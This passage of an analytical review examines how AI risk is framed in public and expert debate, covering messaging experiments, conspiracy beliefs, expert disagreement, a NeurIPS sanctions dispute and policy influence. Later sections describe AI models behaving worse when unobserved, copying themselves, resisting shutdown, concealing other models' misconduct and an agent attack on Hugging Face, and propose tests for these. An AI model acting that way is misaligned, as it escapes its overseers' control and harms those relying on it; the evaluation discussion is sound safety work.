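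Many people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey didn't see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. Americans weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Still, only 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. People who read the Musk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives, so the article may have worked by showing readers that an arms race has drawbacks, which the slogan about winning leaves out.

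Nobody appears to have published a newer experiment of this kind. In 2019 few people had used a chatbot, and the United States had not yet restricted China's access to advanced chips. The 27% figure is evidence that a warning can weaken support for an arms race, but it is a poor estimate of how Americans would respond today.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets the argument out in steps:

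1. Talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype about AI and more investment in it.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from addressing the harm that AI does today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

Both premises are open to doubt. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the growth in concern about extinction. More investment need not make people forget about present harms, and may even give them more to complain about. The argument is stronger where technology executives use their prominence to resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, because this could keep governments from dealing with any harm, present or future.

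Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction happens in people's minds. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

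Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to think that AI could cause one. The next table shows how those headlines affected people's views of present harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would mean that the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

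| What people judged about present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
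| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, about three of the 69 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

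The only sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who had done so rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower. After adjustment, that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe made people more convinced that AI could cause present harms.

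These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace fear of bias or unemployment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes drew the careful conclusion that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

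Participants were consistently more concerned about present harms than about a catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either they didn't take the question about catastrophe literally, or a scale that stops at 10 can't capture the difference between a biased hiring system and the end of humanity.

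Hoes announced the paper on social media by writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the result but objects strongly to this phrase. The complaint is fair, since "sci-fi" implies that the danger is imaginary, and the experiments didn't test whether it is. But the phrase came after the data and gives no reason to doubt the results.

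Headlines could also cause distraction without changing what any reader worries about, because editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi questioned individual readers, so their experiments did not measure effects on news coverage, research funding or regulation.

### Messages that change more minds

Campaigners have tested messages to find out which ones get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting movement because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. It also argues that concern rises more when a message describes lost work, damaged relationships or harm to mental health, and reports that a test with 1,063 people supported this.

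They work for campaign and advocacy organisations, so they have good reason to want to know accurately what persuades people. But the most persuasive message isn't necessarily about the most important risk. A campaign that talks about jobs because extinction is hard to imagine may recruit more supporters, but they may then be satisfied with laws that protect jobs and do nothing about loss of control.

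Talk of job losses doesn't affect everyone equally. Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that presenting automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). This is a little surprising, because informed people usually have firmer opinions. Perhaps they could more easily see how the threat could come true.

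The length of a message matters too. In a study published in 2021, some Americans read a single sentence about AI's benefits, others read one saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read neither. Support for developing AI was 59%, 55% and 58% respectively, so the sentences made little difference. An experiment in May 2024 tested longer texts on about 3,000 Americans. Some read only a definition of AI, while others also read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words. One article described better health care, safer streets and personal tutoring. The other covered the same subjects but stressed errors, surveillance and lost skills. The table shows how far each article moved opinion on a scale of 1 to 7.

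| Opinion | After the positive article | After the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The bad news shifted people's views about twice as much as the good news, or more. It also slightly reduced their belief that science solves more problems than it creates. The good news didn't reduce their support for regulation, which fits the polls in which people want both progress and rules.

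The experiment may exaggerate these effects. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but applied no such test to the comparison group, so the people who remained in the article groups may have been more attentive or easier to interest. Each article also combined several arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether the part about surveillance or the part about schools changed minds.

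The content of a message seems to matter more than its style. In another experiment, 815 people read about AI in language that either did or didn't make it sound human. The wording made little difference to their views, but a text about AI's dangers did change them. This is a reason to doubt that a single loaded word, such as "invader", has much effect without an argument behind it. But comparing AI to immigrants or traitors appeals to much stronger feelings than describing a chatbot as if it had a mind, which is common and mild.

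### What makes people suspect a plot?

Psychologists have only recently begun to study conspiracy beliefs about AI. *Attitudes towards AI* describes a study of 298 people in which those generally inclined to believe in conspiracies viewed AI more negatively. One conspiracy theory it mentions is that people in power want to replace certain individuals with machines. This is a correlation, so it can't show whether believing in conspiracies leads people to dislike AI or whether something else, such as distrust of large companies, leads to both.

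In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 1,897 people to test whether two features of AI systems encourage conspiracy beliefs about AI. The features were autonomy, which is how far a system can act without human instructions, and interdependence, which is how closely its interests match those of its users. In the experiments, people read about an AI system for shopping or banking that had more or less of each. Those who read about a more autonomous system, or one whose interests differed from its users', agreed more with conspiracy theories about AI. In most cases, this seemed to be because they saw a greater threat to society.

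Zhao and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China and found the same pattern in both countries, although the overall level of belief differed. In an earlier survey, they also found that people who thought AI was highly intelligent were no more likely than others to suspect a plot. People seem to worry instead about systems that act by themselves and aren't on their side.

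That is a problem for anyone who warns about AI, because a system that acts by itself and has the wrong aims is what researchers mean by a misaligned AI. An accurate warning might encourage some listeners to believe in a plot, even if the speaker never mentions one. Zhao and colleagues didn't test warnings about takeover, but their results suggest that speakers should explain how good intentions and ordinary competition can produce a dangerous system, so that listeners don't have to imagine a villain.

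The results also depend on what counts as a conspiracy belief. One statement in Zhao and colleagues' questionnaire was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly and violate their privacy. Another was that AI itself intentionally collects information to control humanity. People who agreed with one sort of statement usually agreed with the other, so the researchers combined them into one score. But the first statement is partly true, as the surveillance of Uyghurs shows, so a well-informed person could get a fairly high score without believing in any secret plan.

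*Dark Future* faces the same problem. It presents a questionnaire designed to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI and identify people prone to them. The questionnaire could help researchers, but it needs statements that are clearly false or clearly require a secret plot. Otherwise it will count justified distrust as conspiracy belief.

### Robots, insults and the treatment of people

Many people objected to "clanker" and other insults for robots because they feared that the jokes would encourage contempt for real minorities. Nobody seems to have tested this. The shooter-bias experiments examined whether racial stereotypes about people carry over to robots, not whether insulting robots increases contempt for minorities.

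The closest research concerns friendly machines. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes experiments by Kim, a researcher there, and Ann McGill of the University of Chicago. They found that when AI seems to have human feelings and social skills, people see other humans as more like machines and less deserving of care and respect. Thinking of a machine as almost human apparently makes people see less difference between humans and machines.

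One could argue from this that "clanker" is good for people, because it labels a robot as only a machine. But the linguist Adam Aleksic pointed out that such an insult also raises the machine to the level of a person. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. A direct test would show some people the segregation skits and others jokes about broken robots, then compare how the two groups judge a Black or Mexican job applicant.

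Scientific American reports that Americans who chose robots for different jobs rarely recognised the racial bias in their choices. Polls about race and AI would miss a bias people don't know they have, so researchers would also have to observe what people do.

### Counting frames in newspapers and posts

Text analysis can show whether a frame is common or only seems so because of a few striking examples. To study how people use frames to make sense of AI, Anthis and colleagues analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts are close together. They then used the software to identify clusters, which they named.

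One newspaper cluster, "China Rising", includes "geopolitical", "rising" and "tightening". A Twitter cluster, "Existential Risk", includes "take over", "destroy", "utopia" and "wipe out". Other clusters cover killer robots, job replacement and racial bias. So the race with China and the end of humanity were both established subjects before the arguments of 2026, though the news also covered many more ordinary ones, including vacuum cleaners, banking and knee surgery.

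Software of this kind can't tell whether a writer supports an idea or is mocking it, because a post that says AI will wipe us out and a post that ridicules the thought contain nearly the same words. Anthis and colleagues call the clusters "semantic building blocks" that speakers can combine as they like, and they say they didn't measure the frames' effects.

In interviews with AI professionals, one man in India compared AI companies to the British merchants who bought cheap Indian cotton, sold back the finished cloth and ruined the local textile industry. Another participant mocked the idea of enslaving something more intelligent than ourselves, given how slavery had worked out before. Some people in the industry, as well as its critics, therefore draw comparisons with empire and slavery. But the researchers found the participants through LinkedIn events, more than three-quarters were men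 and half lived in the United States, so the interviews can't show how many professionals think this way.

AI harms some people through ordinary racial discrimination, so for them race is not a rhetorical comparison. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 public texts on this subject, such as news articles, opinion pieces and think-tank reports, with 91 computing research papers. It records the problem, causes and remedies presented in each.

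| What the texts contain | Public texts (28) | Research papers (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to society at large, such as unemployment or pollution | 75% | 40% |
| Stereotyped or missing portrayals of Black people | 43% | 68% |
| A call for better AI development | 43% | 86% |
| A call for regulation | 46% | 5% |

The public texts and research papers differ most in how they explain the problem. Of the 28 public texts, 25 blamed the present policies and habits of institutions, and 21 blamed older racial injustice. Of the 91 research papers, 55 traced the problem to biased training data and generally gave no deeper cause, while 30 gave no cause at all. For example, an article might say that Black workers are concentrated in jobs that AI can automate, while one paper measured whether an image generator makes people's skin too light. It is unclear how many research papers recommended regulation,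 because Smith and colleagues write that none did, but their table counts five.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to anti-Black assumptions that shape both kinds of writing. They point out that neither usually treats Black people as experts who could decide what AI should do, and that only 14 of the 91 papers involved Black communities directly. That is a serious omission in research about those communities. But part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers searched computing publications and left out the social sciences, and computer scientists tend to propose technical fixes for most problems. A sample that included papers by sociologists would probably have contained more about institutions and law.

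News coverage of AI and race is mostly about jobs, schools and pollution, while computing papers on the subject are mostly about data. People who learn about it from these different sources can argue about "bias" without noticing that they mean different things.

### What nobody has measured

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions just after people had read a message. Outside experiments, people hear the same frame for months, from politicians they trust or detest, and often hear opposing frames too. Repetition could make the effects much larger than in an experiment, while argument and forgetting could make them much smaller. Researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later to find out.

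Most of the participants were also American. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study shows what people elsewhere prefer, and Zhao and colleagues' Chinese sample provides some early evidence on conspiracy beliefs. But no experiment seems to have tested how Chinese people respond to American promises of "global dominance", although advocates of caution in China say such promises make their work harder. Nor has anyone tested whether Indians or Brazilians, whose countries are not the main contestants, find the idea of a race persuasive.

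Researchers have tested frames about arms races, extinction, job losses and benefits. The largest gap concerns the frames that are hardest to defend, which present AI as an invader, a replacement population or the secret plan of an elite. Researchers have not tested these in a way that separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts, so it is unknown whether such language changes what people believe about AI or only how they feel about it.

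An experiment could test whether such rhetoric changes people's policy views and their understanding of the facts. Three groups would read about the same incident, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. One version would describe it plainly, another would call the agents foreign invaders, and a third would hint that the company's owners had planned it. A fourth group would read nothing. All participants would then say what they think governments should do and answer factual questions, such as whether anybody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face's computers. If about half of people answer such a question correctly, each group would need about 1,600 members, or more than 6,000 people in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between groups.

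If readers of the "invader" version wanted harsher measures but knew the facts as well as the other readers, the word would have changed only what they gave weight to. If they also came to believe that a foreign government had sent the agents, the word would have misled them, even though every fact in the account was true.

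## Effects on technical research and debate

The language of invasion, betrayal and secret plans could also change what the people who build and test AI systems argue about, what they measure, whom they work with and which problems governments ask them to study. Nobody seems to have compared research groups that hear a lot of this language with similar groups that don't, so there is no strong evidence for any of these effects. A researcher's own account of why they left a job is moderate evidence, and so is a law or speech that repeats a campaigner's words. A plausible story without such a record is weak evidence.

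### How often experts argue about motives

Politicians and campaigners in 2026 often answered a claim about AI by questioning the motives of whoever made it. To find out whether experts do the same, one can look at what they say when they have two or three hours to explain themselves. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series with many guests from AI research and industry. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The method has four steps:

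1. Two AI models separately summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third model combines the summaries.
2. The models break each argument into a conclusion and the premises that support it, including premises the speaker left unsaid.
3. They label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.
4. They pair optimists with pessimists and look for premises that can't both be true. A disagreement counts as a "root" if it would remain after the pair had settled all the others.

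This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can never fully control a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects its abilities to grow gradually enough for engineers to add countermeasures. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has ever kept complex software free of errors indefinitely, and that there could be no chance to recover from the first serious error in this technology. The next table compares the topics that speakers on existential risk discussed with their underlying disagreements.

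| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over how AI will develop and what would follow from it, which research and time can help settle. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project also traced experts' disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. The opposing experts in that project worked together for months, but their views hardly converged.

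Arguments about motives or culture were rare, making up less than 5% of the chains. The study's appendix groups each side's arguments by the mechanism they rely on. In 4 of 101 chains, sceptics explained the fear of AI by something about the people who feel it. They cited a century of robot fiction in two, said that clever men feel threatened by cleverer machines in one, and compared talk of doom to a new religion in another. In 6 of 115 chains, the worried blamed complacency and denial, including among researchers who avoid the subject because it unsettles them. The argument about complacency is also partly a forecast that people will act too late.

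A long interview with a technically trained host probably brings out better arguments than a social media post. The models also extracted only what guests said about AI's risks and effects, so the count may have missed jibes at opponents. Even so, the evidence that talk of motives has displaced technical argument among experts is weak, and this study's findings are mostly evidence against it. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts "may harden into conflicts of identity and value", but they have not observed this.

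### Popular objections without the accusations

Newspaper and blog arguments against existential risk from AI mix claims about the technology with claims about the people who warn of the risk. Timnit Gebru, for example, has called the warnings a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* separates the two kinds of claim by restating three common arguments as premises and conclusions, without attributing them to anyone. Its version of the distraction argument drops the accusation and concerns only whether the warnings have the effects critics describe. Part of the argument still holds, because some priorities do compete. Cleaning biased text out of training data, for instance, may do little to keep a powerful system under control.

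The second argument starts from human weakness:

1. AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. So people can reduce the danger by correcting those failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to correct them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying an AI takeover.

The first three steps support better regulation and training for the people who build and use AI, which would help whether or not a takeover is possible. The fourth step doesn't follow, because engineers may have to study how a takeover could happen to learn which failings matter most. A defender can protect the first step by counting every accident as a human failing, but that makes it true by definition and useless for deciding what to fix.

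According to the third argument, humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The first is to follow the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice: "don't build one." Later chances include withholding energy and chips, refusing to automate the whole economy, keeping AI away from weapons, and switching it off. According to the analysis, the first chance is the most promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did.

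The analysis dismisses later chances to stop a superintelligence too quickly. Its claim that a superintelligence could break into computer networks, manipulate people and make hidden copies of itself depends on defining superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything. A real system might be excellent at programming and still need people to run power stations and chip factories. It would therefore be useful for engineers to ask which dangerous abilities will come first, and how long afterwards people will still be able to switch the system off.

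One of the seven people who wrote the analysis works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these dangers. The premises are numbered, so a suspicious reader can test each one without judging that writer's motives.

### What "species", "enemy" and "slave" leave out

Words such as "species", "enemy" and "slave" suggest that AI is a single being with its own aims, and academic writing often suggests this too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that they most often depicted AI as human-like. Many papers treat AI as a rival that humans must measure themselves against. The review traces this habit to Alan Turing's imitation game. Other papers define dangerous AI by sentience or self-awareness. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality".

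The review is based on a September 2024 search of two academic databases, so it leaves out much of the technical work that laboratories and outside testers publish themselves. This makes it weaker evidence about engineers' work than about scholars' writing.

The podcast study suggests how picturing AI as a rival species could mislead both sides. Only four chains involved a hostile uprising like the one in *The Terminator*, while 14 involved a very capable system that pursues the wrong goals. In six chains, optimists argued that AI is safe because it didn't evolve and so has no drive to dominate. That is a reasonable answer to someone who calls AI a rival species, but it doesn't address the usual worry, that a system would resist being switched off so that it could finish its task. Nobody has shown that the word "species" led any of these speakers to argue as they did.

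Loose terms cause a related problem, because testers can't tell whether a danger is growing until someone has defined what counts as an example of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as if they meant the same thing. Yoshua Bengio did much the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat".

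Researchers who test AI systems usually count specific actions under controlled conditions. The table turns five framed claims into questions of that kind.

| Framed claim | Testable question |
|---|---|
| "AI will betray us" | How often does a model act against instructions when it appears unobserved, compared with when someone appears to be watching? |
| "AI is a rival species" | How often does a model copy itself, or gain access and computing power that its task doesn't require? |
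| "AI is a slave that will revolt" | How often does a model resist correction or shutdown, and does it stop when resistance no longer helps it to finish its task? |
| "The AIs will unite against us" | How often does a model that checks another model's work conceal misconduct, and does it do so more often for copies of itself? |
| "AI is a foreign agent" | Does a model give worse advice or less secure code to users from one country when their requests are otherwise identical? |

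Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks in which an overseer appears to be reading its work, and then the same tasks with no sign of an overseer. The model breaks its instructions 12 times (1.2%) in the first set and 31 times (3.1%) in the second. With this many tasks, the margin of error on the 1.9-point difference is about 1.3 points either way, so the difference is probably real. The result shows that the model usually follows its instructions, but less reliably when there is no sign of an overseer. Testers can repeat the comparison on the next model.

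Such tests are less reliable when a model identifies the situation as a likely test, and they cover only situations that someone has thought of. An imaginative story can help by suggesting a situation to test, as long as testers then measure how the model behaves.

Describing AI in human terms is sometimes useful. Engineers say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen because this helps them predict its moves, and "goal" is a sensible word for whatever an AI agent steadily works towards. Evidence that words like "enemy" have misdirected technical work is weak. The investigations of AI misbehaviour in 2026 consisted largely of counting and reconstructing what particular agents did.

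### National suspicion and scientific exchange

Hostile language about a country can drive away people who come from it. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, worked on Anthropic's Claude models for almost a year before he resigned in September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements", especially an announcement that described China as an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description. The other 60% involved internal information that he couldn't disclose.

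Yao's account is direct evidence that the wording mattered to him, but it concerns one person, and most of his reasons for leaving are unknown. He then joined Google DeepMind, so the United States didn't lose his work to China. He described his research at Anthropic as improving its models' capabilities, so his departure provides little evidence about safety research.

A larger dispute began on 23 March 2026 at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the most important meetings in AI research. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference's foundation published a handbook tying submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that includes Huawei and many other Chinese organisations. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference had previously excluded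 only those on a US Treasury list that officials often use against militants and drug traffickers.

Two days later the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it. On 27 March NeurIPS withdrew the rule and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the database covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required NeurIPS to follow, and blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers.

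The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, had already accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped funding travel to that year's conference and said that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own project funding. The statement still recognises the papers' influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluate them fairly. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) described the second measure too broadly, as a refusal to count the papers when assessing scientists' work.

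The dispute began with a sanctions law and a mistake, and nothing in the conference's explanation portrays Chinese researchers as enemies. National loyalty became an issue afterwards. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home and harm their careers. Exchange continues, however. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and its organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

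Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese collaboration in AI research peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Scientists in the United States blame the decline on visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The pandemic also stopped most travel soon after 2019, so the decline probably has several causes.

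There is moderate evidence that official suspicion limits exchange between the two countries. There is weaker evidence, mostly from accounts like Yao's, that hostile wording limits exchange separately from the laws and investigations that go with it.

Some restrictions have a sound security purpose. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, as Transformer reports, and a government that shares this fear has reason not to help its rival's military suppliers. Safety research can help them too, because a method for finding weaknesses in a model's defences is also useful to an attacker. In 2004, according to Caixin Global, the US Treasury allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing but said that substantially rewriting a paper for a sanctioned party, or writing one with it, could be a prohibited service. A sensible rule like this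 applies to named organisations and particular kinds of help, so it gives nobody a reason to avoid students because they come from China.

Scientists from both countries have kept signing joint warnings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants included Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese Turing Award winner. Their declaration calls on states to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao also signed the statements from the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center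 for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.

Appeals to loyalty can support this kind of cooperation. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels introduces the Venice meeting by recalling the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war. They asked people to set nationality aside and think as "members of the species Man". This appeal to species loyalty united scientists from rival countries without requiring anyone to hate machines.

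A signature involves much less cooperation than joint research, and official contact has been limited. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last such dialogue had taken place in May 2024. Public suspicion also makes specific proposals easy to ignore. When Bernie Sanders met Chinese scientists, his critics accused him of helping Chinese propaganda. But Tsinghua University's account of the meeting mentions shared systems for monitoring risks, which officials could have judged on their technical merits.

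### How frames reach policy

Governments decide which AI problems get public money and which tests the law requires, so a frame that persuades officials can indirectly affect technical work. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts and argue that each treats the future as almost fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They then look for similar assumptions in official policy.

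| Text | What it expects if nobody intervenes | Preferred remedy | Policy with a similar outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence escapes control | An international halt with an "off switch" | Part of the UK AI Security Institute's work |
| Andreessen | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | Free markets and faster development | Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to AI |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Community control and the right to refuse harmful systems | The EU AI Act's attention to present harms |

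The resemblances are real but don't show influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Some policies also have simpler explanations. Biden's 2023 executive order applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Oldenburg and Papyshev read this as an assumption that more computing power means more danger. But officials can measure computing power before a model's release, and they had no equally simple way to measure its abilities. Oldenburg and Papyshev propose watching how systems behave after release and reclassifying them when the evidence changes, which is sensible either way.

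In a few cases, campaigners' words or drafts have entered politics directly. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The center also helped draft California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. This is moderate evidence that warnings about extinction reach lawmakers, but the veto shows that they don't always lead to legislation.

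The review is less convincing when it says that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Both men oppose that agenda, Thiel in his lectures on the Antichrist and Andreessen in his manifesto, and an account of influence should distinguish a warning's supporters from its opponents.

Supporters of vivid language can reply that it brought attention and money to real technical problems. The 2023 letter asking for a pause warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Later that year Britain set up the body that became the AI Security Institute, which now studies deception and loss of control alongside more immediate harms. Its staff have run some of the most informative tests of how AI agents misbehave. Without public alarm, the government might have left this work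 to AI companies.

The evidence that vivid wording drew governments' attention is weak. The timing fits, but ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before the letter, and its success would have drawn their attention anyway. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which von der Leyen repeated, didn't describe AI as an enemy or a replacement population. Funding motivated by concern about AI also doesn't always slow its development. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million, according to Transformer.

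Frames might also divide researchers who could work together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that rival interpretations of AI can become politically important by creating coalitions and demands for policy. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, if researchers who study bias and those who study loss of control each expect the other group to dismiss them, they may stop reading each other's work and confirm both expectations.

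Jedlička offers a theory but no measurements, so the evidence for such a split is weak. In experiments, reading about extinction didn't generally make people less concerned about present harms, but the participants were ordinary readers, not researchers competing for grants. A better test would be to count how often papers on bias and papers on loss of control cite each other, and how many people publish on both, before and after the quarrels of 2023 and 2026. Researchers on both topics need some of the same tools. For example, a complete record of an AI agent's actions can help one investigator find out why it rejected a loan application and another find out whether it lied to its supervisors.
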